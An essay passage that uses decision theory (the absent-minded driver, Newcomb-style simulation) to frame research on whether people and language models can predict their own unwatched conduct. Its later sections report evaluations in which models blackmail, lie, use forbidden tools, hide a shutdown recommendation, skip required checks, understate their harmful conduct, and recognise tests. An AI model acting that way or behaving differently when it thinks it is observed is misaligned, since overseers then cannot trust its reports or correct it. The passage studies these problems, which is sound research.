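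A theory of such players must include each player's beliefs about what the others would do for each switch she might make. *Translucent Players* (2016) gives her a separate set of beliefs for each pair of an intended strategy and a strategy she might play instead. In the ordinary theory, her beliefs for a given intention are the same whichever strategy she switches to. In the prisoner's dilemma with rewards from 0 to 3, suppose a player intends to cooperate and expects the other to do so. If she believes that the other would detect a switch with probability α and then defect, switching is worth 3 − 2α. This is less than the 2 she expects from cooperating when α is above one half, so she then keeps to her intention. The calculation is the same as for two copies with a long record of cooperation, but for the copies a switch was evidence about the other's act, whereas here it would cause the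 other to change.

Theorists who want a player to hold her view of her opponent fixed while she considers switching would call these beliefs irrational when both players choose at once. Halpern and Pass assume that every player is rational, believes that the others would stay rational even if she switched, believes that they believe the same, and so on. They show that if a switch also never changes what the others do or believe, the players can use exactly the strategies that the ordinary theory allows. In the firms' game, that leaves only suing.

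If a switch may change the others' behaviour in any way, the assumption rules out far less. It excludes a strategy only when the worst result of some alternative is better than the strategy's best result, and then repeats the test on the strategies that remain. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, suing yields between −19 and 1 and not suing yields between −20 and 0, so neither firm has to exclude either strategy. With a penalty of 0.5, suing yields at least 0.5 and not suing yields at most 0, so only suing survives. Translucency therefore makes cooperation rationally permissible in the first case but not required, and the firm's choice depends on how likely it thinks a leak is.

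That estimate may be wrong. Bonanno imagines a player who thinks she is playing the prisoner's dilemma with a person, when her opponent is a computer programmed to copy her choice. Cooperating would be best, but defecting is rational given her beliefs. Similarly, a clerk who wrongly thinks nobody can read his intentions may rationally plan to steal when alone, and never learn that few owners hire him because they can tell he would steal.

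Halpern and Pass also allow for a player who doesn't know what he would believe after switching. A man in a cautious frame of mind judges a reckless strategy cautiously, but if he adopted it, he might be in a reckless frame of mind and judge it differently. The clerk has this difficulty when he imagines the light going out, because his outlook may be different when he makes that choice.

### A clerk who cannot tell

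Without the light, the clerk never knows whether the camera is running. He always observes the same thing, so he has only two deterministic policies. Always being honest is worth 5 and always stealing is worth 0.5. Deciding at random doesn't help, because stealing with probability *s* is worth 5 − 4.5*s*. A causal agent who has already been hired also chooses honesty at the till, since stealing is equally likely to gain him 1 or lose him 10.

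This clerk is honest when nobody is watching, but only because he can't tell when that is. His policy doesn't specify what he does when he knows he is alone, because he can't currently observe that. If the owner asks what he would do if he knew, he has to extend his policy to cover that case, and two clerks who behave identically when they can't tell whether they are being watched might extend their policies in opposite ways.

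His plan and his reasoning at the till agree because stealing on one occasion doesn't affect how often he faces the choice. An agent's plan and its reasoning in the moment can conflict when its actions affect which situations it faces and it can't tell those situations apart.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver sits in a bar, planning his trip home along a highway. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he misses both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him and he can't remember whether he has already passed one, so his policy must treat them alike.

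If he can't randomise, his best plan is to keep driving, which is worth 1. But when he reaches an exit while following this plan, he thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving looks worth 2. He now wants to abandon his plan, even though he always knew he would reach an exit and his preferences haven't changed.

Randomising doesn't remove the conflict. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his plan is worth

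*p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)

This is highest when *p* is 2/3, for a value of 4/3. On that plan, he reaches the second exit on two trips out of three, so three in five of his arrivals at an exit are at the first. Suppose he gives 0.6 credence to being at the first exit and reconsiders *p* for the rest of the trip. Continuing with probability 2/3 now looks worth 1.6, while continuing with probability 1/3 looks worth 1.8. The only plan he wouldn't want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9, which is worth only 1.19 when judged from the bar.

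Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, reply that planning and acting involve different considerations, but that there is no paradox. As Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, describe this view, the driver at an exit controls only his present act and takes the rest of his play as fixed. He should therefore assume that at the other exit he continues with probability 2/3, whatever he does at this one:

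- Leave: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue: 0.6 × (2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The acts are equally good, so he has no reason to depart from his plan. In *The Forgetful Passenger*, Aumann, Hart and Perry repeat that the best decision at the planning stage is also optimal at the exits.

This solution depends on the credence of 0.6. Another rule that Piccione and Rubinstein consider reasonable divides the probability of each whole trip equally among the exits the driver reaches on it. He leaves at the first exit on a third of trips and reaches both exits on the other two-thirds, so his credence that he is at the first is 1/3 plus half of 2/3, or 2/3. Leaving is then worth 1.33 and continuing is worth 1.67, so he abandons the plan and drives on. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that with the credence based on frequencies, an agent that treats its other acts as fixed never gains by departing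 from the best plan.

They don't think this settles the matter, because the driver could equally assume that he would repeat whatever he decides now at the other exit. They find both assumptions appealing but neither universally valid. Wei Dai, in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, asks why the driver doesn't just work out his best plan again at each exit and carry it out. He points out that plans that aren't the best can pass Aumann, Hart and Perry's test, and that no plan passes it if the driver can't randomise. A commenter suggests that when the driver reasons from his own position and assumes he will make the same choice at both exits, he goes wrong by counting a trip past both exits twice, although he receives its payoff only once. If his credence changes with *p*, this makes his expected payoff appear highest when *p* is about 0.53.

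Dai's proposal gives the right answer more simply, but it makes the driver's credence about which exit he has reached irrelevant to his choice, which Dai finds unsatisfying. Likewise, if a clerk can't tell whether the camera is on, the clerk's credence that it is on is irrelevant to the clerk's choice.

### Choosing from inside a prediction

If a predictor simulates an agent, the agent may be as unsure of where it is as the driver, because it could be the simulation. Neal thinks a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the agent. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask which credences about being the simulation would lead an agent that uses causal decision theory to the best policy.

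Suppose an agent facing Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. Taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million if the agent is the simulation, but loses 1,000 dollars if it is the real agent. Taking one box is therefore worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars more than taking both. A functional agent also takes one box, but it treats its output as determining both the forecast and the act, whereas the agent here affects only the forecast if it is the simulation and only the act if it is real.

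The choice of credences matters more when the predictor is less reliable. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor who tosses a coin. On tails, she simulates the agent and fills the opaque box if the simulation takes only that box. On heads, she fills it at random, so she is right 75% of the time overall. If the prizes are $2,500 in the opaque box and $1,000 in the clear one, taking one box is the better policy because it earns $1,875 on average, compared with $1,625 for taking both.

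Under the halfing rule, the agent keeps its credence in tails at one half and splits that half between the real choice and the simulated one. Under the thirding rule, it counts how many times it expects to face the choice. It faces a real choice after heads, a real choice after tails and a simulated choice after tails, each with probability one half, so it assigns each a credence of one third.

| Rule | Credence in being the simulation | Advantage of taking one box |
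|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | 0.25 × 2,500 − 0.75 × 1,000 = −125 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 0.333 × 2,500 − 0.667 × 1,000 = 167 |

With these prizes, a causal agent that uses thirding takes one box, which is the best policy, while one that uses halfing takes both. Thirding is the same frequency rule that gives the driver a credence of 0.6. With the usual prizes, the agent takes one box under either rule, so the difference is easy to miss.

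The clerk's owner could detect his policy in a similar way. Suppose that with probability *t*, before deciding whether to hire him, she holds a trial that he can't distinguish from an ordinary shift with the light off. If we count the job as a single shift, an honest clerk can expect *t* trials and half an ordinary shift with the light off. When he sees that the light is off, his credence that he is in a trial is *t*/(*t* + 0.5), which is about 29% when *t* is 0.2. If he steals, he loses the job in a trial and gains 1 otherwise, so at that credence he expects a net loss of about 0.71. Causal reasoning now keeps him honest at the till whenever *t* is above 1/10, even if he ignores what he would have committed to doing. This threshold is slightly higher than the 1/11 he found by comparing whole policies, because he is now weighing a single lapse, and a habitual thief who fails the trial also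 loses what he would have stolen later.

Cooper and colleagues extend the frequency rule to cases where nobody literally simulates the agent, but other parts of the world depend on its policy in more complicated ways. They weight the agent's credence that it is "in" each part by how quickly that part's behaviour changes with the agent's policy. If the dependence is smooth, the best policy is always ratifiable for a causal agent with these credences.

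Worse policies can be ratifiable too, because the test only checks whether a small shift towards some act would improve matters. In one of their examples, two twin sisters, Dorothea and Theodora, face a prisoner's dilemma. Theodora has to choose twice, with a drug that stops her remembering the first time, and she counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea can treat each of Theodora's choices as the result of three simulations of herself, where Theodora follows the majority with probability 5/6. Since Theodora chooses twice, Dorothea's credence that she is in a simulation is 6/7. Three policies are then ratifiable for her:

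| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| 0.36 | 1.68 |
| 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is the best available to her, and the middle one is the worst. So an agent with the right credences can defend the best policy from inside the situation, but still has to compare whole policies to find it.

The result can also fail if the dependence jumps. Cooper and colleagues construct a problem in which no reasonable credences make the best policy ratifiable. They count credences as reasonable if the agent gives some weight to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't occur. The best policy from an earlier standpoint also doesn't always look best to a causal agent. If the predictor relied on the agent's DNA at birth, no commitment the agent made later could affect the forecast. The clerk likewise has reason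 to ask how the owner judges him, because if she goes by his family's reputation, nothing he resolves now will change her mind.

### Testing a forecast of unwatched conduct

So far the clerk has known his own policy. If the light has never been off, he has to extrapolate from what he does when it is on. Suppose he is 70% confident that he is honest in all conditions and 30% confident that he is honest only when watched. Both hypotheses predict the same conduct with the light on, so after a thousand honest shifts his credences are still 70% and 30%. Taking conditional probabilities as basic wouldn't help him decide between the two hypotheses.

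He needs some shifts with the light off that leave a record. If the second hypothesis implies that he steals on one such shift in five, ten honest shifts raise his confidence in the first to about 96%. But whoever checks the record is watching him after the fact, so either he knows about the check and doesn't believe he is alone, or he wrongly believes that nobody will find out. A test of what he would do if he were really alone therefore usually relies on a case in which he only thinks he is. This is legitimate if the two situations look the same to him, because his policy gives the same act for the same observation. If he suspects a test and his credence that someone is watching is above 1/11, he will stay honest even if he would steal when sure of being alone.

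The clerk can make his self-model easier to test by having it predict what he would do when he is unsure whether anyone is watching. If he cares only about the payoffs, he should be honest when he thinks the chance of being watched is 50% or 20%, and steal when he thinks it is 5%. If he values honesty for its own sake, he should be honest at all three. Once he has predicted which pattern he will follow, his conduct at the lower probabilities can prove him wrong without anyone having to convince him that he is completely alone.

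A second difficulty arises when the clerk tells someone his forecast, because he is then describing his unwatched behavior in front of an audience. If the owner asks at the interview whether he would steal, an honest clerk says no, and so does one who is honest only when watched. She can't tell from the answer which he is, even if he knows. Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, proposes a causal theory that evaluates policies, with artificial agents in mind because others may be able to read their source code. He counts it as a virtue of the theory that it sometimes leaves out what the agent has observed, since this helps an agent that needs to give reliable assurances. Such an agent has a reason to do what it said it would do, but the owner still needs evidence, besides the assurance itself, that the clerk is such an agent.

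The clerk's report becomes testable if the owner rewards him for accuracy and gives him nothing for a flattering answer. Suppose he states a probability *x* that he will be honest on the next shift with the light off, and someone later checks the till. He then pays a penalty of *k* times the squared difference between *x* and the result, which is 1 if he was honest and 0 if he wasn't. If his real credence is *h*, he does best by stating exactly *h*. But if a higher figure also improves his chance of the job, so that stating *x* brings him an expected benefit of *bx*, he does best by stating

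*h* + *b*/(2*k*)

If *b* is 5 and *k* is 10, a clerk who is 60% confident of his honesty will report 85%. The owner gets his real credence only if she can promise not to use the answer when she decides whether to hire him. She must also make sure the penalty for inaccuracy doesn't give him a reason to behave as he predicted.

Even a forecast the clerk keeps to himself may change what he does, as the forecasts of the man in Damascus did. Suppose he would steal on 40% of unwatched shifts if he never thought about it, but expecting to steal makes him ashamed and so less likely to do it. If he forecasts a probability *x* of stealing, he steals with probability 0.4 − 0.3*x*. If he forecasts 40%, he steals on 28% of shifts. The only accurate forecast is about 31%. If he instead steals exactly when he forecasts a probability of one half or less, no forecast is accurate.

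To make such a forecast testable, he has to say whether it describes how he will behave after making it or how he would behave if he hadn't made it. An experimenter can then ask him for a forecast before some randomly chosen unwatched shifts. If he forecasts 40%, then steals on 28% of the shifts that follow a forecast and on 40% of the rest, he was right about how he behaves when nobody asks him for a forecast.

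## How well people and language models predict their own conduct

Psychologists and AI researchers have run experiments much like the one proposed for the clerk. They collect forecasts of what people or machines would do in some situation, bring the situation about, and compare the forecasts with what happens. These experiments can't test a forecast about a situation that never arises, so they don't settle whether there is any fact about what Ann would do at a move she never reaches. But if an agent's forecasts turn out to be wrong when tested, it has less reason to trust its forecasts about situations that never arise.

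### Generosity and cheating

People typically think they are more likely than their peers to act selflessly and generously. *Feeling "holier than thou"* (Epley and Dunning, 2000) gives two possible explanations: people may judge themselves accurately and be too cynical about others, or they may judge others accurately and flatter themselves. Comparing these predictions with what people do distinguishes the two. Suppose 80% of a class say they will give to charity, but the class expects 50% of its members to give. If 50% give, the students were right about one another and too generous about themselves. If 80% give, they were right about themselves and too cynical about one another.

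In The Psychologist (2014), psychologists describe several studies in which they asked people whether they would donate to charity, cooperate with a partner in an experiment or vote in a coming election, and how likely their peers were to do the same. Respondents consistently rated themselves much more likely than their peers to do these things. The article reports that people predicted their peers' conduct more accurately than their own, which suggests that their main error is seeing themselves too favorably. People may therefore predict their own giving more accurately by asking how many people like them give.

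Forecasts of cheating have erred in the opposite direction. In *Are We More Moral Than We Think?*, Teper, Inzlicht and Page-Gould (2011) gave one group a maths task on which they could cheat, and asked another group to forecast how much they would cheat if they took it. The first group cheated significantly less than the second group predicted they would themselves. Teper and her colleagues think emotion explains much of the gap, because people underestimate how strongly they will feel in the real situation. Teper, Tullett and colleagues again found that forecasters predicted too much cheating in a later paper, *Perceptions of Affect Shape the Gap Between Moral Behaviors and Moral Forecasts*. Three of its four authors also wrote the first paper, so it isn't an independent replication.

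With separate groups, nobody's forecast can change their own conduct, as the clerk's did when he felt ashamed of expecting to steal. But the design compares only group averages. If 30% of one group forecast that they would cheat and 30% of the other group cheated, every forecast of cheating might still have been wrong.

When the University of Toronto (2011) announced the first cheating study, Teper acknowledged that other research had found people acting less morally than they predicted. The results can all be correct. If people leave out of their forecasts the feelings they will have at the moment of choice, the direction of their error will depend on those feelings, and fear of cheating may affect them more than the wish to give. This makes it hard for the clerk to know which way to correct his own forecast. If he resembles the people who did the maths task, he will be more nervous than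 he imagines when the light goes out, and will steal less than he expects. But he may be too optimistic about whether he would hand in a customer's lost wallet.

### Forecasts by language models

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can also describe how they would behave. In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Each model predicted its own answers better than a different model trained on the same record of those answers did. The researchers took this as evidence that a model has privileged access to itself.

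Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, set a harder test. Language models resemble one another, so a model could forecast its own conduct fairly well just by knowing how AI assistants usually behave. Blandfort and Pawar therefore compared each model's forecasts with forecasts that weren't about that model at all. They tested twelve versions of models from six laboratories, counting three of the more capable models twice, with and without step-by-step reasoning. Nine evaluations measured the models' conduct:

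- how much an applicant's demographic group affects the model's decisions on loans, jobs and parole
- how often it answers exam questions correctly
- how often it drops a correct answer when the user objects
- how often it picks an answer it believes is wrong because that answer earns more points
- how often it uses a forbidden tool under pressure
- how often it breaks an airline's booking policy for an insistent customer
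- how often it passes such a customer to a human
- how often it lies under pressure
- how often it resorts to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die when its goals are under threat

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the third, for example, the conditions are exam subjects, and a model might give in to objections more often in law than in physics. A model that knows itself should forecast higher rates for the subjects where it gives in more. Blandfort and Pawar score this with a correlation, which is 1 if the forecasts rise and fall exactly in step with the measured rates and 0 if they bear no linear relation to them. The averages across models and evaluations were:

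| Who makes the forecast, and about whom | Given a description of the situation | Given the exact test questions |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.24 |
| The model, about capable AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.28 |
| Other models, each about itself | +0.10 | +0.35 |

When asked directly, the models could barely predict where they would behave better or worse. Seeing the questions helped, but asking about AI agents in general worked at least as well as asking about the model itself (+0.28 against +0.24, a difference small enough to be chance). Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, forecast that it would never give in to an objection, whatever the subject. When it was shown the exact questions, its forecasts had a correlation of +0.20, compared with +0.37 for the average rate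 at which the other models gave in.

A sceptic might reply that the models had no individual character to know about. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there was by comparing each model's measured rates with the average for the others. If *r* is the correlation between the two and *c* is the highest correlation that noise in the measurements would allow, the share of a model's behaviour that is its own is at most

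1 − (*r* / *c*)²

If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.9, for example, the share is 0.56. The estimates run from about 0.04 for exam accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, to about 0.97 on the airline tests. So self-knowledge could have helped the models a lot on the airline policy test, but their direct forecasts there had a correlation of only +0.01. That figure is weak evidence because the test had just seven conditions, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on it.

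Blandfort and Pawar also tested whether each model's forecasts fitted its own conduct better than that of other models. When the models saw the exact questions, their forecasts correlated at +0.27 with their own conduct and at +0.25 with other models' conduct. A model also had no advantage in using its own record. Given its measured rates on other conditions, it made forecasts that correlated at +0.19 with its conduct, while a different model given the same rates reached +0.28. The best evidence for some self-knowledge is that forecasts made with the exact questions added a little to what other models' conduct already predicted (a partial correlation of +0.12), though this could also come from reading the questions well.

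Larger models don't clearly do better. On the four evaluations where Blandfort and Pawar could compare them, the frontier models' direct self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement is possible. The gains that frontier models did show were in predicting AI assistants in general.

### The flattering first person

Forecasts that were 15 percentage points too low in every condition would still correlate perfectly with a model's conduct, so Blandfort and Pawar measured the level of the forecasts separately. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, asking a model about "you" rather than about AI agents in general lowered its forecasts by 15 points, or by 9 points when it saw the exact questions. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is desirable, asking about "you" raised the forecasts. Blandfort and Pawar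 added this comparison after seeing the test results, though they had predicted in advance that self-reports would understate harmful conduct. On the test of forbidden tools, direct self-reports were 42 points below the measured rate.

Like the people who expected to give more than they did, the models forecast better when the question wasn't about them. But the errors may have different causes. A model might know its faults and conceal them, as the clerk had reason to do at his interview. To test for concealment, Blandfort and Pawar borrowed a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. They gave a model a list of behaviours and asked only how many of them it would engage in. By comparing totals for lists with and without a particular behaviour, they could estimate its rate without the model admitting to it. These estimates had zero correlation with the models' conduct. This suggests that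 the models weren't simply hiding an accurate forecast, although Blandfort and Pawar say they can't fully rule out strategic answers.

### Training a model on its own record

To test whether models can learn to predict their own answers, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models, training them further on chosen examples. In each example, the model was given several questions of one kind and had to predict how many out of 100 such questions it would answer "yes". The correct response was the model's own measured rate. They then tested the models on kinds of question that the training had left out.

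The forecasts were of each model's tendency to agree. If a model professes a trait 70% of the time when that requires answering "yes" and 50% of the time when it requires answering "no", the gap is 20 points. These gaps differ a great deal between models, so general knowledge of AI assistants helps little in forecasting them. Training raised the correlation between forecast and measured gaps from 0.76 to about 0.95 for Google's Gemma, and from −0.17 to about 0.72 for a DeepSeek model.

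However, the training also changed the conduct that the models were learning to forecast. It moved Gemma's gaps by only 0.05 but Llama's by 0.27, so the trained Llama's forecasts partly described its conduct before training. Blandfort and Pawar call this a fixed-point problem. The clerk had the same problem, because expecting to steal made him steal less. One could measure the trained model again and retrain it on the new results, but this works only if the changes shrink each round.

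The improvement didn't spread far either. The correlation for Gemma's forecasts about demographic bias rose by 0.41. But training had also made Gemma more typical, so the average conduct of other models predicted Gemma's better too, by 0.12. Only the remaining 0.29 can count as self-knowledge. When Blandfort and Pawar trained Llama by Binder's method, its forecasts about bias also improved, but subtracting the part due to typicality removed nearly all of the gain.

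Blandfort and Pawar did reproduce the central result of 2024. After training on 30,000 examples, Llama correctly predicted features of its own next answer, such as its second word, 73.6% of the time, up from 45.8%. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 43.2%. But its direct forecasts of how it behaves across situations hardly improved, with the correlation rising from +0.18 to +0.19. They suggest that training can link a report to a single answer because the model computes that answer in one pass, but a rate across many situations exists only in the model's policy and never appears in any one pass. This explanation is speculative, but the result shows that a self-model can become good at predicting an agent's next act while remaining poor at predicting its policy.

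Knowing one's present state may also differ from predicting one's own conduct. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted concepts into the internal activity of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Under the best settings, the models detected and named these concepts about 20% of the time.

### Telling a model that someone will check

If models can't say what they would do unobserved, researchers can try to find out by varying what they tell the models. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute with 23 models and 628,653 runs. They built 11 simulated workplaces in which a model could do something that people wouldn't approve of, such as hiding a message that recommends shutting the model down. They varied 12 features of each scene independently. A random quarter of runs included a message implying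 that a person would review the model's actions. In one version, the user asks the model to email her when it has finished and says she will check the emails it has sent. The other runs included no such message.

To measure each feature's effect, Järviniemi and colleagues fitted a model of the odds of misconduct:

odds = exp(*b* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*₁₂)

Here *b* is a baseline for the particular language model and workplace, and each *c* is the contribution of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate from 1% to about 2%, or from 33% to 50%. Using odds makes it possible to compare effects on rare and common misconduct.

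Stated oversight had only a small effect on misconduct, and not always in the expected direction. Giving the model a goal, or a goal that conflicted with those of the people around it, had a much clearer effect. In 92% of the cases where these two features made a significant difference, they increased misconduct. Information in the scene about whether people could read the model's reasoning had effects somewhere between those of oversight and goals.

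The study doesn't show that the models behave the same whether or not anyone is watching, because it compares a promise of review with silence about review, and a model that is told nothing about review may still suspect that it is being watched. The clerk stole only when his credence that someone was watching fell below 1/11. If a cue raised that credence from 60% to 95%, he would be honest in both conditions, and an experimenter would learn nothing about what he does alone. Some of the misconduct was also probably accidental. In one workplace, many models approved a system for release without reading all the records they were supposed to check, and expecting a review may do little to prevent a mistake that a model doesn't know it is making.

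In terms of the clerk's three cases, the experiment changed what the model observed. The researchers recorded every run.

### When a model may recognise the test

A model that suspects this may behave as if someone is watching, whatever the scene tells it. Suppose a model misbehaves 20% of the time when it believes it is alone and 2% of the time when it believes someone is watching. Researchers put it in a scene with no observers, but on a fraction *q* of runs it recognises the test and behaves as it would if watched. They then measure a rate of

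0.20 × (1 − *q*) + 0.02 × *q*

If *q* is 0.6, they see misconduct on 9.2% of runs. They would see the same rate from a model that never recognised the test and misbehaved 9.2% of the time when alone. Unless they know *q*, they can't tell which model they have, even though the first misbehaves more than twice as often when alone.

Järviniemi and colleagues searched written reasoning for signs that the models recognized a test. In 6,794 runs by Claude Opus 4.5, a judge model found 344 in which Opus was convinced that it was in a test or an artificial scene and 1,701 in which it considered the possibility, together 30% of the runs. Mentioning oversight changed the odds of such suspicion in the three Claude 4.5 models about as much as goal conflicts and threats did. So a cue meant to change whether a model believed it was watched also affected whether it believed the scene was real. If the model's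 conduct changes when the cue is added, an experimenter can't be sure which belief was responsible.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look better. In one run, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly concluded that a security alert about its own misconduct was part of a test, so it refused to take part and never passed the alert to a human. The scoring rules counted this as misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues considered estimating how recognition affects conduct overall, but their data didn't support a strong conclusion.

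Making the scenes more natural might help, but it conflicts with the need to observe some misconduct. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw none in their first versions, so they altered the scenes until some appeared. They concede that this makes the scenes less like ordinary use. Blandfort and Pawar ran 24 versions of the blackmail, leaking and lethal scenarios 20 times each, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never took the harmful action. The models may generally avoid such actions, or they may have recognised well-known tests.

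A model may recognize a test without saying so. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for signs of recognition inside six models whose internals researchers can inspect. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt said the model was talking to a real user and the other said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference within the pairs as a direction along which to score other prompts. At the best layer of every model, an ordinary user's prompt scored closer to real use than a test question did more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Yet when the models answered 1,000 test prompts three times each, at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign that it suspected a test.

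The prompts that scored as most test-like were hardly more likely than others to make a model mention testing. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed a model's activity towards the "test" end of the scale, the model usually mentioned testing more often, so the signal can affect what a model writes. Test questions differ from ordinary conversation in style and subject, and the signal could reflect that difference alone, so these results don't show that the models believed they were being tested and kept quiet about it. Even so, a researcher who discards the runs in which a model mentions a test can't assume that the remaining runs show what it does when it thinks nobody is checking.
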